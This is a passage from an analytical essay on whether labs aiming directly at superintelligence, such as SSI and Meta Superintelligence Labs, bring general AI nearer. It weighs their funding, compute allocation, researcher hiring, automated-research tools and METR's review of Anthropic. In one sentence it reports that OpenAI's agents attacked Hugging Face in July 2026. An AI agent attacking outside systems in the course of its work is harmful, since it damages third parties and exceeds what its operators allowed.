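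Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left for Meta's new superintelligence unit in mid-2025, and Sutskever took over. A year later SSI had released no notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). By August 2026 the company had more than 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

SSI and NVIDIA announced the largest investment on 27 July 2026 in *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026). NVIDIA was investing in SSI and giving it access to Vera Rubin, its newest computing platform. The companies expect this to increase SSI's compute about tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. Neither company disclosed the amount invested, how much compute SSI had before, or when the new chips would arrive.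 Press reports put the investment at about $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $7 billion or $8 billion. The $8 billion figure is more consistent with the sum of the separate rounds.

Nvidia invested after seeing unpublished research that SSI has shown to hardly anyone else outside the company. That is some evidence that the research is promising, but Nvidia also had commercial reasons to invest. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, expects the money to come back to Nvidia through purchases of its processors. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* notes that the deal also took a customer from a rival, since SSI had previously relied mainly on Google's chips.

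### Sutskever's "age of research"

Sutskever gave the fullest public account of his thinking in November 2025, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when laboratories made progress mainly by adding data, parameters and compute. He thought that adding more would still help but was unlikely to produce leaps like those of the previous decade, so the field was returning to research. He thought the basic weakness of current models was that they generalise far worse than people do.

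SSI's approach is mostly secret. Sutskever has told associates that he found a "different mountain to climb", and in July 2026 he said the work concerned "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

If he is right that ideas are now the bottleneck, a straight-shot laboratory is well placed, because it can run many modest experiments without customers, and the extra compute its rivals buy with revenue is less useful than it was. Events since the interview count against that view. The models behind the steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came from the companies that had scaled the most, though outsiders can't tell how much of the rise was due to scale and how much to new ideas. Within a year of the interview, SSI itself wanted ten times more compute. That is consistent with looking for ideas first and scaling them afterwards, but it moves SSI into competition where laboratories with products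 have the advantage.

Sutskever also argued in the interview that SSI was less outmatched than its funding suggested. He said its rivals use much of their compute to serve customers and much of their researchers' effort on product features, which narrows the gap in resources for research. The argument is sound, but the remaining gap is still very large. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would take about eight months to spend as much as SSI has ever raised.

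Sutskever was less firm than in 2024 about releasing nothing. He still liked being out of the daily competition, but said SSI might change its plan if superintelligence turned out to be a long way off, or because he saw value in letting the world experience powerful AI instead of only reading about it. A laboratory that releases models for those reasons could still put research first, but it would no longer be taking the straight shot he had described to Bloomberg.

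### The model expected in August 2026

In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had just got access to what would be the most important model release of the year, but he didn't name the model. Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI, passed on a rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training.

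Globes reported the next day that Baker expected the release by early the following week. It also reported that observers believed SSI had built a model that updates its own weights, the numbers that determine its answers, while reading. Today's models keep a new document in a temporary store that disappears when the conversation ends. A researcher at the University of Toronto said he had tried a model from an unnamed company that seemed to know everything he had written in 15 years.

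If SSI has such a model, that would be important for general AI, because a laboratory without products would have beaten much richer companies to fixing the memory problem that counts against GPT-6 Astra. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant quoted by Globes, was more cautious. He expected a lean model for a new niche, not a replacement for the leading ones, and warned that constant learning might change its character in unexpected ways.

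The evidence for the model is weak. Baker and Casado both work for firms that own part of SSI, and the other accounts don't identify the company. On 22 October, almost two months after the predicted date, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* described SSI's funding and goal but didn't mention a model. It is unclear whether SSI has released one since. The August rumours therefore can't yet count in favour of the straight shot.

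### Other young laboratories

SSI is one of the research companies that the press calls "neolabs". Singh cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 neolabs founded over two years that had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. If the total includes all of SSI's $8 billion, the other 28 have raised an average of about $540 million each, which buys little compute by current standards.

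Few of the laboratories that share SSI's interest in safety also share its straight-shot plan to build superintelligence before releasing any product. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. It wants to build AI that extends human will and judgement, and it already offers Tinker, a product that lets developers adapt AI models to their own purposes. Conjecture, a smaller company, has worked on a design that deliberately limits an AI's abilities so that people can follow its reasoning. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit, looks for safety mechanisms that people can analyse before anyone uses the system.

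### When customers began to pay for research

The best evidence on how laboratories with products pay for research comes from Anthropic, which published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results on 2 November. The table below uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The research figures are minimum estimates because Anthropic doesn't disclose the exact split.

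| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion |
| Revenue left after serving, partner fees and marketing | 2% | 66% |

In early 2025 customers paid for almost none of Anthropic's research. The remaining 2% of revenue came to about $23 million, while research compute cost more than a billion dollars, so investors paid for nearly everything, as they do at SSI. A year later the remainder was about $10.8 billion, well over the cost of research compute. After staff and other expenses, the company still had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, but that is small compared with the cost of its research.

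A laboratory with products can therefore spend years running a service that earns too little to support research, while still needing investors. Product revenue large enough to support research comes late and, in Anthropic's case, came very suddenly.

The prospect of that benefit also attracts investment well before the benefit arrives. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The total raised is more than 17 times SSI's, although SSI has raised a lot for a company with no revenue. Anthropic has since completed its public share sale, which was expected to raise as much as $100 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

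OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. It filed confidentially for a listing and then postponed the sale to 2027. But the writer Ed Zitron published its audited figures for 2025, and the *Financial Times* verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, which left OpenAI to find nearly $21 billion from sources other than customers. Even the best-known AI product in the world therefore did not pay for its maker's research in 2025, though OpenAI may have followed Anthropic towards breaking even since then.

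### Slower growth and dearer compute

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47% from the second quarter, when it had grown about 144%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Causes included a $2 billion accounting charge for a programme that matches employees' donations and, more important for research, the price of compute.

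Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so it bought extra capacity under short contracts that cost much more than its long-term ones. ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that this short-term capacity cost $5 billion and that the quarter's compute and infrastructure costs totaled $9.9 billion. That quarterly total is more than SSI has raised since its founding.

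Prices for customers are also falling. Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Parmy Olson, writing for Bloomberg Opinion, thinks many businesses now want AI that is good enough instead of the best available. In a September survey of 200 companies that she cites, cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for more than a third of business use, up from 23% a year earlier. Microsoft and Meta have also reduced their use of Anthropic's models.

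One quarter is limited evidence. Growth of 47% a quarter, if it lasted, would multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year, and thezvi expects growth to pick up again. But Olson's argument matters even if Anthropic does well. Products speed up progress towards general AI only while customers will pay extra for more capable models. If most customers choose last year's abilities at a lower price, a laboratory with products earns less from each advance and has more reason to make existing models cheaper. Cheaper models help research somewhat, because laboratories also use them internally.

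### An illustration with two laboratories

An invented example shows the trade-off between having more research compute now and having more later. Two laboratories each start with 100 units of compute. The first uses 40% of its compute to serve customers and doubles its total compute every year. The second has no customers, uses all its compute for research and grows its total by 30% a year.

| Year | Research compute, with products | Research compute, without products | Running total, with products | Running total, without products |
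|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 130 | 180 | 230 |
| 3 | 240 | 169 | 420 | 399 |

The laboratory without products has done more research than the one with products after two years, but slightly less after three, and the gap widens quickly from then on. Pursuing superintelligence directly would look better if general AI were achievable within two years, but selling products would look better if it were five years away.

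That result depends much more on some assumptions than on others. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change to the example | Year in which the laboratory with products moves ahead in total |
|---|---|
| Customers take 27% of its compute | 3 |
| Customers take 60% | 5 |
| A quarter of its research compute goes into product features | 4 |
| It grows by 50% a year instead of doubling | 7 |
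| The other laboratory gets ten times its compute in year 2, then grows by 30% a year | 9 |
| Both laboratories grow at the same rate | Never |

The share of compute that goes to customers matters far less than how fast the laboratory's compute grows. The 27% in the first row, Tom's Hardware's upper estimate for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, doesn't change the year. Customers are worth having only if they, or the investors they attract, make the laboratory's compute grow considerably faster than it otherwise would.

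Both kinds of laboratory have recently grown faster than the example assumes. Anthropic's spending on compute nearly quadrupled between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, and SSI raised roughly $1 billion, $2 billion and $5 billion in successive years. With fourfold annual growth for the laboratory with products and two-and-a-half-fold for the one without, the crossover still comes in the third year. Money is only a rough stand-in for compute, and SSI's investors may not keep increasing their contributions at that pace.

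The example's most favorable assumption for SSI is that the two laboratories start with equal compute. If the one with products began with ten times as much, as a large company might, it would do six times as much research in the first year and never fall behind. A straight-shot laboratory would then have to make more progress with each unit of compute. It could if it had found a better method, or if secrecy and freedom from deadlines made its researchers more productive. Sutskever is betting on a better method, and the example doesn't test whether he is right.

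### If investors stopped paying

Investors have withdrawn from AI before, when programmes disappointed them. Suppose that in the example they withdraw at the end of the second year. The straight-shot laboratory is 50 units ahead but has no income, so it can continue only until its savings run out. The laboratory with products did 120 units of research that year. If its revenue can pay for half that amount, it will overtake the straight-shot laboratory within another year.

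This is true only if its products already earn more than they cost. A collapse in early 2025 would have left Anthropic with almost nothing to spend on research, and it would have had to cut back nearly as sharply as a laboratory with no customers.

By late 2026 Anthropic could pay for its current research, but it had committed to buying far more compute than it was using. Its commitments came to $895.4 billion, with about $447.5 billion due before December 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Its $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit would cover the difference for some time, but the plan depends on revenue continuing to grow or investors continuing to contribute.

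Anthropic could avoid only part of these payments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report on an earlier, smaller total of $518 billion. Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of that or would owe it regardless of how much compute it used. Some contracts are easier to end. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted in Willison (2026). That clause would save Anthropic money in a slump, but it also lets SpaceX take the chips back.

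SSI has about 50 employees, so it could presumably stop its large experiments and keep developing ideas for years on money that Anthropic would spend in a few weeks. However, the terms of its agreement with Nvidia are not public, and if they require fixed payments for the new chips, SSI would have much less freedom to do this.

Investors can also change a laboratory's direction without withdrawing their money. Globes reports that some SSI investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. Anthropic's founders are better protected from such pressure because a special share gives their company 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders. Shareholders who dislike the spending can still sell, which would make it harder to raise more money.

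How much such a collapse would delay general AI depends on what survives it. If SSI closed, its unpublished findings would survive mainly in the memories of a few dozen people, who might not be free to use them elsewhere. If Anthropic failed, its published work and the chips already in place would remain. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes a $34.5 billion loan for some of those chips, secured by the equipment itself. Lenders who seized the equipment would want it used, so another laboratory could probably rent it cheaply. Chips not yet ordered would be the greater loss, because frightened investors might not pay for them for years.

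## What the aim takes from other work in compute and researchers

AI laboratories spend most of their money on chips and researchers, and neither supply can grow much within a few months. A laboratory that expands its work on superintelligence may therefore take chips and researchers from someone else. Whether this delays general AI depends on what they would otherwise have been doing.

A laboratory divides its chips among serving customers, running experiments to learn which ideas work, and doing the final training runs for the models it releases. Two laboratories with the same number of chips can do very different amounts of research if one uses more of them to serve customers.

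For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and Anthropic the equivalent of 1.19 million, which put OpenAI 46% ahead. But only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went into research and training, whereas Anthropic's share was at least 66% in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic's share was already that high at the end of 2025, OpenAI's lead in compute for research and training was at most 11%.

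### How laboratories divide their compute

The most detailed public breakdown of spending is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based it on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors that September. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models) and $1 billion for research. However, the $1 billion was one year's share of a research cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which would make the amount spent in 2024 $2 billion. It then combined research and training, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them. The result is $5 billion for research and development and $1.8 billion for inference, or about 74% and 26%.

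Epoch AI also estimated how much of the $5 billion went into the final training runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip per hour). The lowest values give about $130 million and the highest about $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of the $5 billion. Epoch AI's central estimate for all the models combined is around $500 million, a tenth of the research and development total.

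These figures are rough because the documents contained projections for the last quarter of 2024, and the $1.8 billion presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their research compute before selling shares in Hong Kong, and had published most of their models. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run with this formula:

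cost = operations ÷ (peak speed of the chip × fraction of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is in operations per second, and the 3,600 converts seconds to hours. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations needs about 11 million chip-hours on chips that have a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and run at a quarter of that speed. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $22 million.

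By this method, final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12% without that model family. Three companies are a small sample, but at all three, most of the research compute went to work other than final runs, such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

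A change of aim would have the most effect on experiments. Two laboratories could spend the same amount on a final run but investigate completely different questions during the rest of the year.

There are newer figures for the split between research and serving, but not for the share that goes to final runs. The Anthropic figures come from Tom's Hardware's analysis of the company's share prospectus.

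| Laboratory and period | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 74% | about 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 51% | at most 44% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 27% |

The small remainder in Anthropic's rows is free access to Claude, and its research figure includes the staff's own use of Claude.

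The share of computing power going to research fell at OpenAI and rose at Anthropic. OpenAI's research still had more computing power than before, because the company's total more than quadrupled in 2025. Half of the total at the end of that year was about three times as much as three-quarters of the total a year earlier. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Anthropic's rising share may partly reflect a shortage of chips. The company had more demand than it could serve, and with more chips it would probably have given a larger part of them to customers.

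Anthropic's total compute spending has grown fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, and OpenAI's has grown threefold a year, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

Even so, a laboratory can't put all its computing capacity into one enormous model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes You as saying that this would be "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needs its chips for customers and experiments. He calculates that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require ten times more capacity each year. At the fourfold annual growth OpenAI achieved in 2024 and 2025, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. A laboratory that believes superintelligence depends mainly on model size therefore has to wait for chips, even if superintelligence is its stated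 goal.

### The move into post-training

Post-training is everything a laboratory does to a model after pre-training, including reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the company's gains came from post-training alone. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final training took less compute than GPT-4.5's, although its development probably took more, counting experiments. It suspects that OpenAI could have used more compute for the final training but didn't want to take the time because of strong market pressure.

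If that is right, it slightly favours a straight-shot laboratory, which could have taken the extra months, though it could also have used them badly.

Post-training also gives a laboratory more opportunity to favour one aim over another. Pre-training on a huge mixture of text is much the same whatever the laboratory wants to build, but in reinforcement learning the laboratory must choose the tasks on which the model is rewarded. A laboratory that wants an automated AI researcher will choose a lot of programming and experiments, while one that wants a general office worker might choose scheduling, negotiation and spreadsheets. The spending figures above don't separate post-training from other research, so they can't show how much laboratories already differ in the tasks they choose.

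### Chips that serve either aim

Most of the compute spending on superintelligence would also serve general AI. SSI is getting Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform to pursue superintelligence directly, and Anthropic has ordered up to $44.6 billion of capacity on the same platform from one supplier, Nscale. The data centres, the networks and the software that keeps thousands of chips working together can also serve either aim. Anthropic says it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it can move capacity between purposes without buying anything new.

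Some spending would be hard to justify for general AI alone:

- Training models on problems that no person has solved. A capable person can't prove most of the famous open conjectures in mathematics, so a general AI doesn't need to either.
- Superhuman systems for one field, like Microsoft's diagnostic system, if the laboratory never broadens them.
- Methods for supervising AI whose work people can no longer check.
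- Large experiments with unusual methods that turn out to lead nowhere.

None of the laboratories publishes what it spends on these, and some of them may not be large. thezvi reports that OpenAI solved 90 of the top 500 open mathematical problems in October 2026 using an average of three hours of its "Pro-level" compute per question. That is very little for a company with well over a million chips, though it excludes the compute used to train the model.

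Safety work is difficult to assign to one aim. *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update from OpenAI, reports that the working time the company's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. Some of the increase came from new staff and some from researchers who moved over from other work, so this is a documented case of a laboratory diverting researchers. But the growth sped up after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July. Those agents were not superintelligent, and a company that only wanted a general AI that could work unsupervised for customers would have had to fix the same behaviour.

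Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had put a fifth of its research compute into work needed only for superintelligence, with research taking half of its total, that work would have used roughly 1% to 1.5% of the world's supply. This might still have delayed general AI if OpenAI was going to reach it first, because the work would have taken a tenth of OpenAI's own compute.

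The same estimate suggests that a new superintelligence lab need not take its chips from general AI research. The five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The chips a new lab rents may come from the rest, which nobody was using to try to build general AI.

That claim was easier to make in 2025 than it is now. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts suggest that chips are scarce. When they are, a buyer with new money gets some of its chips by outbidding others, and part of the money only raises the price. This effect should weaken as manufacturers build more chips, but training more researchers takes much longer.

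### How extra money goes into scientists' pay

The economist Austan Goolsbee studied the same problem in government research in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research spending goes on salaries, and the supply of scientists is inelastic, meaning that higher pay brings in few additional ones, at least for some years. When a government increases its research budget, a large part of the increase therefore goes to higher pay for scientists who were already doing research.

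Suppose raising pay by 20% attracts 10% more researchers. The wage bill rises by 32%, since 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32, but the number of researchers rises by only 10%. Someone who measures research by its budget would think it had grown about three times as much as it had.

Goolsbee tested this with wage data from the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey. Government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, saw no such rise. He concluded that conventional estimates of how well research policy works may be 30% to 50% too high.

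Companies that get no government money also have to match the higher pay or lose their scientists, so the same private budget pays for less research. Goolsbee describes this as government funding "directly" crowding out private inventive activity.

Companies usually do the spending in AI. If one laboratory doubles what it pays for a rare skill, its rivals must pay more or do without it.

His percentages don't carry over, however, because compute, not salaries, is the main research cost at a leading AI laboratory. A rise in pay that would have used up a physics department's budget might take a few per cent of Anthropic's. The shortage of people does carry over. If ten researchers in the world know how to do something and a superintelligence laboratory hires five of them, other employers can't make up the loss by paying more.

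AI itself may ease the shortage. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its members. The questions were hypothetical, but researchers who would give up 40% of their team for a tool must consider some colleagues replaceable. They would also give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their compute, which suggests that even at OpenAI, compute limits a team about as much as its size does.

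### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta's hiring in 2025 is the clearest example of a company using the word "superintelligence" and a great deal of money to recruit researchers from other companies. In June 2025 it agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The division's early recruits included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

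The size of the offers is disputed. Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that only a few people in senior roles could expect packages that large, and that they were not simply signing bonuses. The *New York Times* reported one package of about $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme and co-founded a start-up.

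In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some in Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), the long-term research group that Yann LeCun founded in 2013. The cuts spared TBD Lab, the team with many of the expensive new recruits. LeCun, who doubts that language models can lead to human-level AI, announced in November that he was leaving to start a company. That company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, works on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. It raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round in March 2026, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

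Meta had reasons to reorganise besides pursuing superintelligence, so the changes may not have been a simple diversion from long-term research on general intelligence, although the timing fits that explanation. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers that spring, and a company in that position might have cut its research group and hired from rivals even without that aim. LeCun had also disagreed with the industry's direction for years and might have left anyway.

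Yann LeCun continued his line of research after he left Meta. He now has a billion dollars and a company devoted to it, whereas at Meta he had to compete for resources with people who thought he was wrong. His departure may have brought general AI nearer if he is right about what it needs. If he is wrong, some researchers and money have moved to a dead end, but Meta's main effort has lost little. People who left FAIR for other jobs are harder to track, and some of their projects probably stopped.

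The effect of Meta's hiring depends on where the researchers came from. Someone who moves from OpenAI to Meta does similar work at both, so the field doesn't lose a researcher. It may even gain if that person's knowledge helps Meta catch up, since a second laboratory close to the lead makes early general AI more likely. But a move sets work back by months, breaks up a productive team and may leave the leading laboratory without the one person who understood some part of its system. Daniel Gross left one superintelligence project for another when he moved from SSI to Meta, so his move can hardly count as a loss to general AI caused by the aim.

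Meta also gave the new division a lot of compute. Epoch AI's median estimate of the division's compute at the end of 2025 is the equivalent of about 996,000 H100s, fourth among the five developers it covers. The estimate ranges from 606,000 to 1.64 million because outsiders don't know how Meta divides its chips between the division and its other uses of AI. If Meta would otherwise have used those chips to improve advertising, moving them added compute to general AI research and probably brought general AI nearer. If they would have gone to the old research group, the effect depends on which group would have used them better.

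The models Meta has released since then don't show whether the hiring changed when general AI will arrive. Even if one is strong, the same people might have built something similar at OpenAI a few months sooner. A weak model might still be better than what Meta's old organisation would have produced. To measure the effect, we would have to know how 2026 would have gone if those researchers had stayed in their former jobs. The episode does show that a rich company can hire away dozens of the field's most sought-after people within a summer, much faster than anyone can train new ones.

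### Universities and new researchers

High pay also brings people into the field. A physicist who would have gone into finance may choose AI instead, and so may a student deciding on a degree. An ambitious aim can attract people who wouldn't come for the money, because some researchers want to work on superintelligence but have no interest in improving a customer service chatbot. This is consistent with Goolsbee's argument, since inelastic supply means only that new people arrive slowly or in small numbers. His data also came from fields where the government was paying for defence work, which may inspire fewer students.

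The evidence about where AI researchers go is better than the evidence about how many new ones superintelligence has attracted. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, in a 2023 article in *Science*, found that about 70% of people finishing doctorates in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Nearly all of this happened before laboratories began to put "superintelligence" in their names, so the newer aim can't have started the shift to industry. It may have strengthened the shift, since the pay offers of 2025 were far higher than any university could match.

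When AI researchers leave a university for a laboratory, the university loses people who would have taught the next researchers. The laboratory's short-run gain is therefore partly offset later, when fewer trained researchers are available. Researchers can leave even before finishing their own academic training, as Deitke did.

Academics who stay at universities still lack the compute for some research. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the most expensive single training runs cost close to a billion dollars. Final runs are also the smaller part of the expense, if Denain and Wu's figures are typical. A university that obtained enough chips for one large run would still lack the experiments a laboratory uses to learn how to do it. Its researchers can study finished models, improve methods that work at a small scale, or try neglected approaches that don't need many chips.

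This could delay general AI if the missing idea only looks good at a large scale and no company wants to try it. It matters less if companies are already testing the promising ideas. Denain and Wu also point out that a follower who learns what works can skip many of the failed experiments, so academics can benefit from the laboratories' spending as long as the laboratories publish enough or others can work out the method from the finished model.

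Whether high pay attracts more researchers than it crowds out depends largely on when general AI arrives. A student who began a five-year doctorate in 2025 because of Meta's offers will finish in 2030. If general AI arrives before then, the pay will mostly have moved existing researchers around, apart from attracting newcomers from neighbouring fields who could start work at once. If it arrives in 2040, a decade of additional researchers could easily outweigh the disruption of one summer's hiring, unless universities have by then lost too many of the people who would have trained them.

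## Building an automated AI researcher first

The strongest argument that pursuing superintelligence directly brings general AI nearer is that an automated researcher could shorten the remaining research, including the research still required for general AI. It would ease the shortage of researchers, because a laboratory could run as many copies of it as its chips allow.

### From Good's argument to OpenAI's targets

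The British mathematician I. J. Good published the argument in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at all intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Good's intelligence explosion starts only after superintelligence has been built. By then general AI would already exist, so the explosion can't speed its arrival. The version laboratories now act on starts earlier, with AI that can program, run experiments and analyse results but still lacks much of what general AI requires.

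Altman said in October 2025 that he expected OpenAI to have an AI research intern by September 2026, according to The Information. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's next target is to have an automated researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published the assessment itself. In its November update, OpenAI asked readers not to take its reporting as a sign that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement. So it apparently wants AI to do much of the research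 while people continue to direct the work.

### When the detour pays

Building a research tool takes effort that could have gone straight into general AI. A simple calculation, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how good the tool has to be to make up for that effort.

Suppose general AI is R years of work away at today's pace. A laboratory puts a share s of its effort into the tool for t years and the rest into general AI. After that, all its work goes m times as fast. It has done (1 − s)t years' worth of the work by the time the tool is ready, so

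total time = t + (R − (1 − s)t) / m

The detour pays if this is less than R, which means

m > (R − (1 − s)t) / (R − t)

If the laboratory has five years of work left and spends half its effort on the tool for one year, it will then have 4.5 years' worth of work remaining and four years until the original finish date. To finish early, it only needs the tool to make research more than 1.125 times as fast.

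| Years of work left | Share of effort on the tool | Years spent on it | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | half | 1 | 1.06 |
| 5 | half | 1 | 1.125 |
| 5 | all | 1 | 1.25 |
| 5 | half | 3 | 1.75 |
| 1.5 | half | 1 | 2 |

The tool might also fail. Suppose it doubles the speed of research if it works and does nothing if it doesn't. In the second row of the table, success brings general AI after 3.25 years and failure after 5.5. The laboratory gains 1.75 years or loses half a year, so building the tool shortens the expected time if the chance of success is above 22%. In the last row, a doubling only breaks even, so the tool isn't worth building even if success is certain.

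The detour therefore makes the least sense for general AI when general AI is already close. But a laboratory that aims at superintelligence has more work ahead and may take the detour anyway. Suppose general AI is 1.5 years away and superintelligence is six, and the laboratory can build a tool that makes research 1.5 times as fast by spending half its effort on it for a year. Superintelligence then arrives after about 4.7 years instead of six, while general AI arrives two months later than it otherwise would.

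For most values in the table, though, the required speed-up is small. The question is whether real tools provide it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside estimate comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and internal surveys. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline requests and METR neither asked nor got to try the unreleased models itself.

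The main evidence that METR could publish is a trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted by thezvi. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access. Based on this and other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

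Including unreleased models changes the estimate. Anthropic reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. As thezvi concedes, a sceptic looking only at the public models could see one jump, at the Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were probably more important in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in the rate of progress from 1 to 1.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the five-year example, general AI would arrive after about 3.6 years with a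 tool that good.

Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it. Rodriguez describes what is left in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that any of them could have kept it going this long. The acceleration also began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. Researchers told METR that they now hand Claude ten ideas at a time, which lets them try ideas they would once have skipped. This is reasonable evidence that AI helps, but it hardly supports a number as exact as 80%.

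### What Anthropic removed

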